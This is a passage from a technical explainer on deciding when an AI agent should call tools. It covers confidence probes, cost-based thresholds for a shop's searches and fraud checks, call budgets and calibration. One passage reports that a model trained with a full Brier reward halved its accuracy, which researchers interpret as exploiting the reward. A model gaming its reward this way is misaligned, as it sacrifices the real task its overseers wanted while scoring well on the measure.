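3. If the probability is below a threshold, the software begins the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it begins the reply with "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues from there, and can still do the opposite.

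With the threshold at 0.5, this produced the 38% cut in tool calls, with a 1.7-point loss of accuracy. Calls dropped by 0.66 per easy task, where tools are less needed, and by 0.24 per hard task. Accuracy on hard tasks fell by only 0.8 points.

Results again varied widely around the average, from a loss of 9.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B to a gain of 5.2 on Llama-3.3-70B. The gain probably has little to do with the probe. Llama-3.3-70B made between 2,804 and 2,976 calls and scored between 88.4% and 89.2% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so the opening sentence had little effect on whether it called the tool. When the researchers forced each reply to be either a direct answer or a tool call, the threshold did control the number of calls, but accuracy fell to 79.0% at best. Results for the four Qwen models are easier to interpret, ranging from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 4.0.

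The researchers also compared the probe on Qwen3-4B with stated confidence, self-asking, and first-token likelihood, which is the probability that the model's reply opens with a tool call. They used the same opening sentences each time. With no gate, the model scored 89.2% and made 0.94 calls per task.

| Signal | Accuracy at about 0.76 calls per task | Accuracy at about 0.5 calls per task |
|---|---|---|
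| Hidden-state probe | 90.4% | 84.8% (0.46 calls) |
| Self-asking | 87.1% | 81.4% (0.50 calls) |
| First-token likelihood | 85.6% | 78.4% (0.45 calls) |
| Stated confidence | No such setting | 82.4% (0.52 calls) |

Stated confidence has a gap in the table because its scores were tied on at least 40% of tasks. Three cutoffs all gave 1.03 calls per task, and the next one tested gave 0.52. Han and colleagues saw the same bunching in a much older model. First-token likelihood probably did worst because it measures how inclined the model is to call a tool, which is what the gate is supposed to correct.

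The probe learned from 900 labelled tasks in the same environments, while the other signals had no training, so some of its lead may come from those labels and not from any special quality of hidden states. A developer could also use labelled tasks to correct stated confidence (recalibration), though this can't separate tasks that have the same confidence score.

### Whether models "already know"

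The probe shows that a model's hidden states contain information about whether it will fail. The researchers conclude that models already know when they need a tool and fail to act on it, but it is less clear what that information is, or whether it amounts to knowing that a tool is needed.

Part of the problem is that the labels record whether the model failed without the tool, not whether the tool would have helped. A task is labeled as needing the tool even if the model also fails with it, and as not needing the tool if the model makes a lucky guess, such as whether a number is prime. To predict the benefit of a call, researchers would need to run each task with and without the tool.

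The probe may also be detecting features of the question. Hard tasks in When2Tool contain enormous numbers, long programs and invented names, which a classifier could learn to recognize without measuring the model's ability. There is some evidence against this, because the probe's AUROC was at least 0.83 within each difficulty level, so it did more than separate easy tasks from hard ones. But each level mixes 15 types of task, and recognizing the type would help too. A second probe, trained only to tell easy tasks from hard ones, scored 82.2% at a similar number of calls, compared with 84.8% for the original. The researchers accept that this small difference doesn't rule out surface cues. A classifier trained only on the wording of the tasks would be a more direct test.

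Performance fell on more realistic questions. The probe for Qwen3-4B, applied without retraining to six sets of questions that call for web-style searching, had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80. Probes retrained on each set did only a little better on most of them, with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.84.

Retrained probes still cut searches by up to 56% without losing accuracy, but a plain instruction cut them by almost as much. On 250 HotpotQA questions, the unguided model made 802 searches and got 26.0% right. Telling it that tool use was mandatory reduced this to 367 searches with the same accuracy, apparently because the model searched once and stopped. The probe's best setting used 404 searches and scored 28.8%, which is seven more correct answers than either.

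All six models are small or medium-sized open models, and the method needs access to their internals. The companies that run the strongest closed models could train such probes, but the shop, as an outside user, could not. Lin and colleagues also found no study testing whether probes trained on factual questions can predict correct actions over long sequences of tool calls.

The shop would rarely need a probe of this kind to decide whether to search its records, because an eligibility rule already requires the search. The difficult decision is whether to run the fraud check, and that depends on the customer's honesty, not on the model's ability. To train a probe for that decision, the shop would need past claims that it later found to be honest or fraudulent, because running the model without tools would not produce a useful label.

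### Scoring the call itself

The signals above mostly help an agent decide whether to seek help. Before issuing a refund, for example, an agent also needs to know how likely the tool call is to be correct. *MICE for CATs* estimates this from the model's internals, using model-internal confidence estimators (MICE).

The model first writes a complete tool call. Software then decodes the hidden states at each layer into text as if that layer were the last, a technique called the logit lens. Early layers give near-random strings, while later ones come closer to the final call. A second model measures how similar each layer's text is to the final version. The researchers hypothesized that a call which took shape gradually deserves more trust than one that changed sharply in the last few layers. A classifier combines these similarities with the call's raw confidence, which is the product of its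 token probabilities excluding formatting, to estimate the probability that the call is correct.

To judge the result, the researchers defined expected tool-calling utility. A correct call that the agent executes earns 1 credit, a withheld call earns nothing, and a wrong call that the agent executes loses L credits:

utility = (correct calls executed − L × wrong calls executed) / all proposed calls

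If the confidence score is well calibrated, the best policy under this scheme is to execute a call when its confidence is above L / (1 + L). The threshold is 0.1 when L is 1/9, 0.5 when L is 1, and 0.9 when L is 9. Broecker and colleagues used the score with L = 1 for their "I don't know" filter.

Suppose the agent proposes ten refunds, six of them correct, and L is 9. Paying all ten gives a utility of (6 − 36) / 10, or −3.0. A gate that lets through only five refunds, all correct, gives 0.5. If one of those five is wrong, the utility is (4 − 9) / 10, or −0.5, which is worse than the 0 from never paying a refund.

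The researchers trained MICE on 1,500 calls to 50 different functions and tested it on 750 more, using three Llama models of 3 or 8 billion parameters. When the penalty for a wrong call (L) was 1/9, the choice of confidence method made no significant difference. When L was 1, the better version of MICE scored between 0.071 and 0.100 credits per call, significantly more than raw confidence corrected against past results. When L was 9, uncorrected raw confidence lost between 0.32 and 1.53 credits per call. MICE was the best method at that penalty, but it gained only 0.013 to 0.024 credits per call, barely more than an agent that never called a tool.

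The most important input to MICE was a familiar signal, raw confidence. In the better version of MICE, it was about three times as important as any single layer's similarity score. For functions missing from the training data, MICE did no better than corrected raw confidence. That correction needs only token probabilities, so a developer without access to a model's internals may not lose much by using it instead of MICE.

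The training labels limit what the shop can learn from the score, because they counted a call as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer for the user's request. If a dishonest customer asks for $120 back on a real order, a refund call with the right order number and amount matches the request. A classifier trained this way could give that call a confidence of 0.98, and the refund would pass even the 0.9 threshold.

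## Choosing the threshold from costs and benefits

Even if 0.98 is an accurate estimate of the chance that a claim is genuine, it may not be high enough to pay the claim unchecked. Whether it is depends on what the fraud check costs, how often it catches a fraudulent claim, and how much the shop loses by paying one. A developer can calculate the threshold from these quantities, but the calculation differs between a tool that finds an answer and one that tests a decision.

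### When a search is worth five cents

Suppose a customer bought a grinder "about three weeks ago" and asks whether they can still return it under the shop's 30-day policy. The agent can answer from the message alone, or spend $0.05 on the record search to get the exact date. Let p0 be the chance that its answer is right without the search, p1 the chance with it, and c the cost of the search. The stake, S, is what the shop gains from a right answer, such as a satisfied customer, plus what it loses from a wrong one, such as the cost of handling a complaint.

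Without the search, the expected result is p0 × gain − (1 − p0) × loss, which simplifies to p0 × S − loss. With the search, it is p1 × S − loss − c. The search pays when the second figure is larger:

(p1 − p0) × S > c, or equivalently p0 < p1 − c/S

The right-hand side is the threshold for a gate on answer confidence. If p1 is 0.95 and the stake is $1, the threshold is 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.90, so an agent that is 85% confident should search. If the stake is only $0.10, the threshold drops to 0.45, and the same agent should answer without searching. Below a stake of about 5.3 cents, searching is never worth the cost.

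Raising the stake to $100 lifts the threshold only to 0.9495. The threshold can never exceed p1, even if the search is free, because a search can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Models often follow misleading search results that an ideal reasoner would ignore. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-120B for a paragraph about "Sky Blue". Without search, it described the color and got a perfect score for factual accuracy. With search, it received pages about an English football club and an American women's team, wrote about the teams instead, and scored 0.58.

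The value of p1 also varies from one request to another. Let r be the share of wrong answers that the tool repairs and h the share of right answers that it spoils. Then p1 = (1 − h) × p0 + r × (1 − p0), and the rule becomes:

p0 < (r − c/S) / (r + h)

Wu and colleagues' counts for GPT-OSS-120B, given earlier, imply that r is about 0.44 and h about 0.32. If all gains and losses are the same size, even a free search is worthwhile only when p0 is below 0.58. This estimate is crude, but it shows how far the threshold can fall when a tool often does damage.

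### When a fraud check is worth a dollar

The fraud check tests a payment that the agent is about to make, and the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Paying a dishonest claim loses the whole refund, while a false alarm may only delay an honest customer. Let p be the chance that the refund is legitimate, s the share of bad refunds that the check catches, and L the loss from paying a bad one. The check costs c every time. It also wrongly flags a share f of legitimate refunds, at a cost of D each. The shop should run the check when its expected saving exceeds its expected cost:

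(1 − p) × s × L > c + p × f × D

Solving for p gives the threshold above which the agent can skip the check:

p = (s × L − c) / (s × L + f × D)

For a refund with L = $1,000, s = 0.9, c = $1, f = 0.02 and D = $10, the threshold is 899 / 900.2, or about 99.87%. Checking is therefore worthwhile even when a claim is 99% likely to be honest. Checking 1,000 such claims costs $1,000, plus about $198 for false alarms, and saves an expected $9,000.

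| Loss from a bad refund | Skip the check above |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 99.87% |
| $120 | 98.9% |
| $10 | 87% |
| $1 | Never worth checking |

A $120 claim with a 0.98 chance of being genuine is therefore worth checking, since the check would save an expected $2.16 and cost about $1.20. A gate that reused the 0.90 threshold from the returns question would skip it. These figures assume that the agent's probabilities are accurate, and confirming a probability like 99.87% takes thousands of past claims.

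The calculation also assumes that the shop would pay if it didn't run the check. For a doubtful claim, it might refuse instead. Doctors face the same problem when deciding whether to test a patient, treat without testing, or do neither. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give the two thresholds that Pauker and Kassirer derived for this problem in 1980. If paying a refund takes the place of treatment, the upper threshold is the formula above. The lower one, below which the shop should refuse without checking, is:

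p = ((1 − s) × L + c) / ((1 − s) × L + (1 − f) × D)

With the same numbers, this comes to about 92%, so the shop would turn away a customer who is 90% likely to be honest, without spending a dollar to find out. This happens because D is $10, which may be fair for a short delay but is far too low for refusing someone a $1,000 refund that the shop owes.

| Cost of refusing an honest customer (D) | Refuse without checking below | Pay without checking above |
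|---|---|---|
| $10 | 92% | 99.87% |
| $200 | 34% | 99.4% |
| $1,000 | 9% | 97.7% |

The upper threshold hardly moves, but the lower one depends almost entirely on how much the shop cares about an honest customer's loss.

A larger stake doesn't always make a check more worthwhile. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proved that as the cost of a mistake rises, the best choice can move from acting, to checking, to declining without a check. Suppose a claim is 95% likely to be honest and D stays at $200. The agent should pay claims below about $107 without checking and check those between $107 and about $37,000. Above that, even a "clear" result leaves roughly a 0.5% chance of fraud, which is too high to justify paying the claim. The dollar spent on the check would therefore be wasted, and the claim needs a better check or a person.

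### Information that can change the decision

These rules apply the value of information, which is the most a decision-maker should pay to learn something before deciding. It equals the expected result of the best decision with the information minus the expected result of the best decision without it. For the $120 claim at 0.98, the fraud check is worth $1.96, and an error-free check would be worth $2.40. If the agent would pay the refund whatever the check returned, the check would be worth nothing.

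A calculation of a check's value shows a saving only when it includes the option of not paying. A developer can easily leave that option out and score the check by how much it should reduce the expected loss from the planned payment. Wang and colleagues point out that this expected reduction is always zero. A "suspicious" result raises the estimated loss, a "clear" result lowers it, and the average over both is the agent's original estimate. Software using this score would never run a check that cost anything.

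Wang and colleagues built a gate, AMV-Guard, that applies the correct calculation to facts an agent remembers from earlier sessions. In their example, an agent can use a shipping address it saved sixty days ago to send routine printed documents, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable. They tested the gate by holding the action and the evidence fixed and changing only the size of the possible loss. The gate ran a check in 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. In the high-loss cases, its rate of letting harmful actions through was 0%, compared with 64.2% for a version that did not factor in the loss.

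In a larger test on ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for assistants, harmful actions went ahead in 66.7% of cases with no gate and 23.7% when the agent ran every available check. AMV-Guard let through every safe action and no harmful ones, and its checking cost was 38% lower than that of running every check. The results were weaker in AppWorld, another simulated environment, where Wang and colleagues transferred only the core of the method. Harmful actions went ahead in 7.9% of cases, and the gate allowed only 70.5% of safe actions. The gate also had advantages that a shop may lack, including figures for each check's reliability.

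Evaluating checks one at a time can miss useful combinations. The carrier's delivery photo and the fraud check might each be too weak to change a refund decision alone, but together they could change it. When Wang and colleagues let AMV-Guard look two checks ahead on trial cases, the share of safe actions it allowed rose from 17% to 100%, and it allowed no harmful ones.

Prices also matter when an agent chooses among several tools. Suppose that resolving a case correctly is worth $2. The record search costs $0.05 and would raise the chance of a correct resolution by 10 percentage points, which is worth $0.20. The fraud check costs $1 and would raise that chance by 30 points, which is worth $0.60. Only the search is worth buying, even though the fraud check is more useful. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Scores Are Not Decisions* that a threshold on usefulness alone cannot produce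 this choice, because any threshold low enough to allow the search also allows the fraud check.

The proof assumes that each tool's contribution adds to the others, but when a task needs two tools together, either one may be worthless alone. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a model to estimate whether an agent should stop adding tools to its list or continue, given the prices of the remaining tools. On retail customer-service tasks, this cut the average number of lookup tools available to the agent from 7 to 4.4, with about the same task success. When costs mattered less, a carefully tuned threshold on usefulness per dollar did about as well as the trained model.

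### Giving the model the probabilities

Instead of putting these calculations in the software, a developer can give the model the estimates and let it reason about them. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, tested this approach on three tasks. They represent cost as a discount, so that each tool call multiplies the eventual reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The agent should search when:

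γ × p1 ≥ p0

With p1 at 0.95 and γ at 0.9, the threshold is 0.855. A discount models delay well, because delay makes a right answer less valuable. It models the shop's search fee less well, because the shop pays the five cents even when the final answer is wrong, while a discount reduces only the value of a right answer.

The simplest task is a version of Pandora's Box, a classic problem in economics. One of several boxes contains a prize, and the agent knows each box's probability of containing it. The agent can commit to a box, or check one first and accept the discount γ. Ding and colleagues summarize the best strategy as committing when the likeliest box has a probability above γ. This rule is exact for two boxes, because a failed check reveals where the prize is. With three, the agent can still be unsure after a failed check. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and γ is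 0.6. Checking the likeliest box first is worth 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or 0.48. Committing to it immediately is worth 0.5, so the agent should commit even though 0.5 is below γ. The researchers used the full calculation to judge the model's choices.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, played 100 games with three boxes. When it had the probabilities and could reason before acting, it followed the best strategy in 94% of games and earned an average reward of 0.625, close to the maximum of 0.649. It followed the best strategy in 20% of games when it had the probabilities but couldn't reason first. When it could reason but didn't have the probabilities, the rate was 23%, as expected, since the best strategy depends on them.

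The second task used 1,000 questions about mostly obscure facts, with an optional document search. With each question, the model received estimates of p0 and p1. For p0, the researchers used the model's stated confidence, corrected against past results, which removed most of its calibration error. For p1, they used the model's average accuracy after a search, which was the same for every question. Searching reduced the reward by between 35% and 90%. Always searching earned 0.213, never searching earned 0.226, and letting the model decide without the estimates earned 0.283. With the estimates, the model earned 0.293. This gain is small and may be due to chance, although the model adjusted its searching to the size of the reduction more than it did without the estimates.

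In the third task, the model had to write code to read a data file without knowing its format. It could test one formatting detail at a time or run its code, and each test or run reduced the reward. File names contained hints, such as "tsv" for a file that separates values with tabs, and a small classifier turned the hints into probabilities. The researchers also trained versions of the model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward.

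| Average reward | Without estimates | With estimates |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.229 | 0.240 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.259 | 0.268 |

The model trained with estimates changed its approach as the relative penalties for testing and running code changed, while the model trained without them always ran a test first. Its advantage was statistically significant at two of the four penalty settings, those where the penalty for running code was lowest relative to testing. But always running code first, using the most likely format, did about as well at three of the four settings, so for a choice this simple, a developer could get most of the benefit from a few lines of code.

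Bad estimates can also cancel the benefit. When Ding and colleagues corrupted 40% of the classifier's predictions, the average reward fell to 0.251, below the 0.259 of the model trained without estimates. Confidently wrong estimates reduced it to 0.203.

Wang and colleagues adapted Calibrate-Then-Act as a baseline for comparison with their own gate on ToolSandbox. The adapted version ran few checks, and harmful actions went ahead in 63.6% of cases, barely fewer than with no gate. Their adaptation may not show the method at its best, but the result suggests that a method designed to reduce searches needs to be tested again before it is used to guard payments.

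### Need is easier to predict than benefit

A tool helps with some questions and not others, but using one value of p1 for every question ignores this difference. Wu and colleagues separate three things that a policy should consider. Need is whether the model would do badly without the tool. Utility is the score with the tool minus the score without it. Affordability is whether that gain justifies the cost. In terms of the search rule, need depends on p0, utility is p1 − p0, and affordability is the comparison of utility with c/S. A tool can't improve a perfect answer, so need limits utility, but high need doesn't guarantee that the tool will help.

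Wu and colleagues measured utility by making the same comparison on six tasks. These are the results for GPT-5.5 on four of them, starting with the task described earlier, with the share of requests on which it used the tool in brackets:

| Task | Never | Always | Free choice | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing named things (search) | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| Questions from real users (search) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 (32%) | 0.94 (40%) |
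| Short factual questions (search) | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 (49%) | 0.76 (11%) |
| Hard word problems (calculator) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 (29%) | 0.76 (4%) |

Requiring GPT-5.5 to search lowered its score on the short factual questions by eight points. When search was optional, the model searched on nearly half the questions, although search improved the answer on only about one in nine questions.

Even an accurate tool can make answers worse if the model uses it badly. When Wu and colleagues made Llama-3.2-3B use a calculator on 1,319 word problems, the model corrected 10 wrong answers but changed 219 right answers to wrong ones. The calculator was reliable, but the model often failed to set up the right calculation or to use the result.

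Asking the models whether they needed help didn't solve the problem, because their answers changed with the wording of the question and GPT-5.5 sometimes used a tool after reporting that it didn't need one. Wu and colleagues therefore trained small neural networks on the hidden states of the six open models. One type, the latent need estimator, predicts whether the model will do badly without the tool. The other, the latent utility estimator, predicts whether the tool will improve the answer.

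Need was usually easier to predict than utility, probably because need depends only on the model and the request, while utility also depends on what the tool returns and how the model uses it. For GPT-OSS-120B describing named things, the need estimator had an AUROC of 0.78 and the utility estimator 0.69. The need estimator had the higher AUROC in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and search task. Adding a description of the tool to the utility estimator's input did not reliably help.

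Utility is also harder to learn from ordinary records because a single run shows the outcome with the tool call or without it, but not both, as *ToolGate* (2026) points out.

The probe in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* also predicts need. Such a signal works well when the tool is almost always right and the model can use it, because the model then benefits from the tool almost exactly when it needs it. A capable model using a calculator for long multiplication is one example. Web search is less predictable, because a model may need help with a question because the subject is obscure, and the web may have nothing useful on it either.

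### Spending a limited number of calls

So far, the agent could buy any call that was worth its price, but many services also limit the number of calls. Suppose the shop allows only two fraud checks a day, and four disputed claims arrive. The value of each check below is its expected saving minus the expected cost of a false alarm, calculated with the earlier accuracy figures and D = $10.

| Time | Refund | Chance it is legitimate | Value of a check |
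|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | $120 | 98% | $1.96 |
| 10:00 | $60 | 95% | $2.51 |
| 13:00 | $900 | 97% | $24.11 |
| 16:00 | $400 | 90% | $35.82 |

Every check is worth more than a dollar, so an agent that considers each claim separately will use both checks by 10:00, for a total value of $4.47. Saving them for the afternoon would be worth $59.93. In general, an agent limited to K calls does best by making the K with the largest positive gains rather than the first K that are worthwhile.

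Wu and colleagues tested whether models could manage a budget themselves. They gave each model $10,000 for 500 requests and varied the price of a call. The prompt included the number of requests answered and calls made so far. Most models made fewer calls as the price rose, but they still regularly exceeded the budget, even when the prompt stated how many calls remained. When the models had to work out that number themselves, all of them failed to control their spending. They were also poor at saving calls for the requests that would benefit most. The software should therefore enforce the call limit.

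The researchers then used the need estimator to rank the requests and gave the available calls to those at the top. With calls allowed on 40% of requests, this raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on multiplication problems from 0.66 to 0.82, and Gemma3-27B's score for describing named things from 0.67 to 0.71. But GPT-OSS-120B's score on questions from real users fell from 0.57 to 0.53, perhaps because search usually made that model worse on this task. The comparison also favored the estimator, which ranked all the requests at once, while the model's own calls counted in order of arrival. A support agent couldn't rank all its claims this way because they arrive throughout the day.

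A live service can instead put a price on using up its budget. *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (2026) does this for a related problem, choosing which model should handle each incoming task on a limited budget. It subtracts a "shadow price", the value of what the same money could achieve later, and adjusts that price as spending changes. If the shop's past claims suggested a shadow price of $10 per check, the agent would skip the two morning checks and keep its budget of two for the afternoon. The software would raise the price if spending ran ahead of plan and lower it if money was likely to be left over.

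The shop also has to decide what happens to a refund when it skips the check. Under its eligibility rule, a disputed claim without a "clear" result can't be paid, so saving a check for the afternoon would leave the morning's customers waiting. If the shop wants to pay small claims unchecked when checks are scarce, it has to write that exception into the rule.

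## What miscalibrated confidence does to a threshold

An exception for small claims is only as safe as the confidence score is accurate, because a threshold calculated from costs assumes that a score of 0.95 means a 95% chance of being right. In the returns question, the record search costs $0.05, the stake is $1, and the agent should search whenever its answer confidence is below 0.90. If the agent reports 0.95 for answers that are right only 75% of the time, the gate skips the search. Searching would have raised the chance of a right answer to 95%. That gain is worth $0.20 and the search costs $0.05, so each skipped search loses the shop an expected $0.15.

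Underconfidence causes needless searches. If the agent reports 0.80 for answers that are right 95% of the time, the gate triggers a search that can't improve on them, and the shop wastes $0.05 each time.

If a search always leads to the same accuracy, both losses follow from one formula:

cost of a wrong decision = |true chance of being right − threshold| × S

The stated score affects the loss only by determining which side of the threshold a request falls on. With the threshold at 0.90, an agent that reports 0.85 when its true chance of being correct is 0.30 is badly miscalibrated, but it loses nothing because it searches anyway. Overconfidence can cost far more than underconfidence at this threshold. A skipped search costs up to $0.90, if the answer is always wrong, and a needless search costs at most $0.10.

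The fraud check leaves much less room for error. For a $120 refund, the shop should skip the check only when the claim is more than 98.9% likely to be honest. If the agent reports 99.5% for claims that are honest 95% of the time, it is overconfident by only 4.5 percentage points, but the shop loses an expected $4.21 each time it skips the check. On the returns question, an error of that size could cost at most 4.5 cents.

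### A good average can hide bad decisions

Suppose the agent reports 0.9 for every returns question. Half the questions are about the customer's own purchases, and the agent gets all of these right. The other half are about gifts, and it gets 80% of these right. Overall it is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is zero. If the stake is $0.50, the threshold falls to 0.85, and the gate skips the search for both kinds of question. Skipping it is a mistake for gift questions, because a search would be worth 7.5 cents and cost 5 cents.

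The loss is tiny in this case, but the same pattern is expensive with refunds. Suppose the agent reports 99% confidence for each claim in a set of $120 claims. Half the claims come from groups of customers who are always honest, and half from groups who are honest 98% of the time. The scores are again perfectly calibrated on average, but the gate pays every claim unchecked and loses about $0.96 on each claim in the worse half.

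Moving the threshold can't fix this, because the good and bad cases have the same score. The developer has to measure calibration for each kind of request, and then give the gate another input, such as whether the item was a gift.

### Search raises confidence in wrong answers

Using a tool can also change what a confidence score means. As described earlier, Xuan and colleagues found that search raised a small model's confidence in its wrong answers, while running code lowered it. Their full results also include a version of the model that was instructed to use a tool but not trained to do so. The table gives each version's average stated confidence on the questions that all three got wrong, so the differences don't come from the versions failing on different questions.

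| Questions | Tool | No tool | Instructed | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (facts) | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

The version without tools and the trained version differed by statistically significant amounts in both directions. Xuan and colleagues suggest that a search nearly always returns something, so the model gets no warning when the results don't answer the question. The model may also treat searching itself as due diligence.

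This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. It used different kinds of question for the two tools, and confidence on the mathematics problems started at about 0.97, so it could hardly rise. Using the same questions for both tools would be a better test.

Search probably narrowed the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, while making the remaining wrong answers harder to spot. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 15.5% without tools to 43.1% in the trained version, which had an ECE of 0.528. A model that is right 15.5% of the time and about 88% confident has a gap of more than 0.7.

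That is a problem for any gate that runs after a first search. Han and colleagues' agent, UALA, uses the same threshold before and after searching. At a threshold of 0.90, a wrong answer with the average no-tool confidence on Natural Questions (0.879) would trigger a search, but one with the trained version's average (0.948) would pass. The gate after the search needs its own threshold, which the developer should set using answers the agent gave after a search.

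Even then, the shop needs its rule for comparing customer numbers, because a search that returns the wrong customer's order may make the agent more confident in a wrong answer.

### Training a model to report better confidence

Xuan and colleagues then tried to correct the overconfidence during training. The usual reward for a search agent depends mainly on whether its final answer is right. They added a term for the stated confidence, q, with y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

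reward = y − λ × (q − y)²

The second term is the Brier score, and λ sets its weight. When λ is 1, a right answer with zero confidence earns 0, and so does a wrong answer with zero confidence. A model can therefore avoid any penalty by giving poor answers and reporting no confidence in them. The researchers' own design, the margin-separated calibration reward, removes this overlap:

- Right answer: 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²)
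- Wrong answer: −β₂ × q²

The two β values are positive and set the strength of each term. A right answer always earns at least 1, and a wrong one never earns more than 0. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions:

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no calibration term | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Brier term, λ = 1 | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 |
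| Brier term, λ = 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 |

The full Brier term produced the best calibration but halved accuracy, which the researchers interpret as the model exploiting the reward. Its AUROC was still 0.941, meaning its confidence was nearly always higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An organization that could send every doubtful case to a person might find such a model useful, although people would have to handle about 78 of every 100 questions.

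The margin-separated reward also reduced ECE on SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions outside the training data. ECE fell from 0.610 to 0.192 for the smallest model and from 0.441 to 0.150 for a 7-billion-parameter model, with similar or better accuracy. But the remaining error is large for a gate. It was about 0.30 on Natural Questions, and a gap of 0.20 was enough to cause a serious mistake in the first returns example.

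Running code alone did not produce good calibration either. Before the extra training, the code-using model had an ECE of 0.692 on AIME 2024 and 0.151 on the easier MATH-500. Afterwards, these fell to 0.573 and 0.057.

The comparison with simpler corrections was weak. Xuan and colleagues tested temperature scaling, which makes confidence scores less extreme, but they used one fixed setting instead of fitting it to past results. A fitted correction might have removed much of the calibration error without retraining the model. It could not have matched the gain in AUROC, because rescaling the scores doesn't change their order.

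### How often current models guess

These models all have 3 to 7 billion parameters. A different kind of test, AA-Omniscience, gives some indication of whether the strongest models recognize the limits of their knowledge. It is a test of factual knowledge, run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in which a model can decline to answer. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

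In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at its maximum effort setting. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), only Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on accuracy in the same test, so a model can know a great deal and still guess often. Guessing can decline from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the Google model's gains on the firm's overall index partly to fewer hallucinations.

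The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not among all questions. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 59%, it answers about 24 wrongly and declines about 16. The rate doesn't measure calibration, because it leaves out how confident the model was in each guess. A model that guesses often but gives its guesses a confidence of 0.3 could still work well with a gate.

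The rate matters more to a developer who has no gate and relies on the model to admit when it doesn't know. Switching models could then change how often the agent seeks help, even with the same prompt and tools. Comparisons over time also need care, because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October, removing questions that had become too easy and adding new ones.

### Calibrated steps can make a miscalibrated run

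A support conversation takes several steps, and a developer may want one confidence score for the whole run. Lin and colleagues use a coin to show that multiplying the steps' scores can give the wrong result even if each step is perfectly calibrated. Suppose an agent has two steps that each succeed half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 is correct for both and the product is 0.25. If both steps succeed when the coin lands heads, the run succeeds half the time, but if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the run never succeeds.

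For two steps with success rates a and b, the chance that both succeed is:

a × b + ρ × √(a(1 − a)) × √(b(1 − b))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. Suppose the support agent finds the right order 90% of the time and reports the right delivery date 90% of the time. Multiplying the two gives a 0.81 chance that both steps succeed. But if both steps fail only when the agent picks the wrong customer, ρ is 1 and the true chance is 0.90. A gate set at 0.85 that relies on the product would stop this run unnecessarily.

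Overconfidence at each step usually does more damage than correlation between steps. If four independent steps each report 0.95 but succeed 85% of the time, the product of their confidences is 0.81, but the true chance that all four succeed is 0.52. Lin and colleagues found a similar effect in chains of four questions, where an ECE of 0.16–0.20 for single steps grew to 0.36–0.53 for whole chains. In one set of chains where they could separate the causes, overconfidence inflated the product by about 0.47, while correlation shifted it by about 0.05.

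A developer can avoid multiplying by asking the agent at each step how likely the whole task is to succeed. To score these forecasts, Lin and colleagues propose the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), where a trajectory is a complete run and a checkpoint is a point at which the agent makes a forecast:

TC-ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate_b − average forecast_b|

This is the ECE formula with forecasts in place of answers, and the software compares each forecast with the final outcome of its run.

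The researchers tested two models on 300 HotpotQA questions, allowing up to six steps per question. They tested two more on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent has up to 50 steps to complete a chore. The gaps below are the average forecast minus the actual success rate, so a positive number means overconfidence.

| Model and task | Success rate | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps |
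|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four models became more overconfident as their runs went on, although Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 forecasts. Gemini was more accurate than Qwen2.5-32B on the same questions but worse calibrated, with a TC-ECE of 0.248 compared with 0.125. Qwen's lower figure doesn't show how its calibration changed during its runs, because it combines forecasts from every step, so early underconfidence offsets late overconfidence. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the signed gap at each stage.

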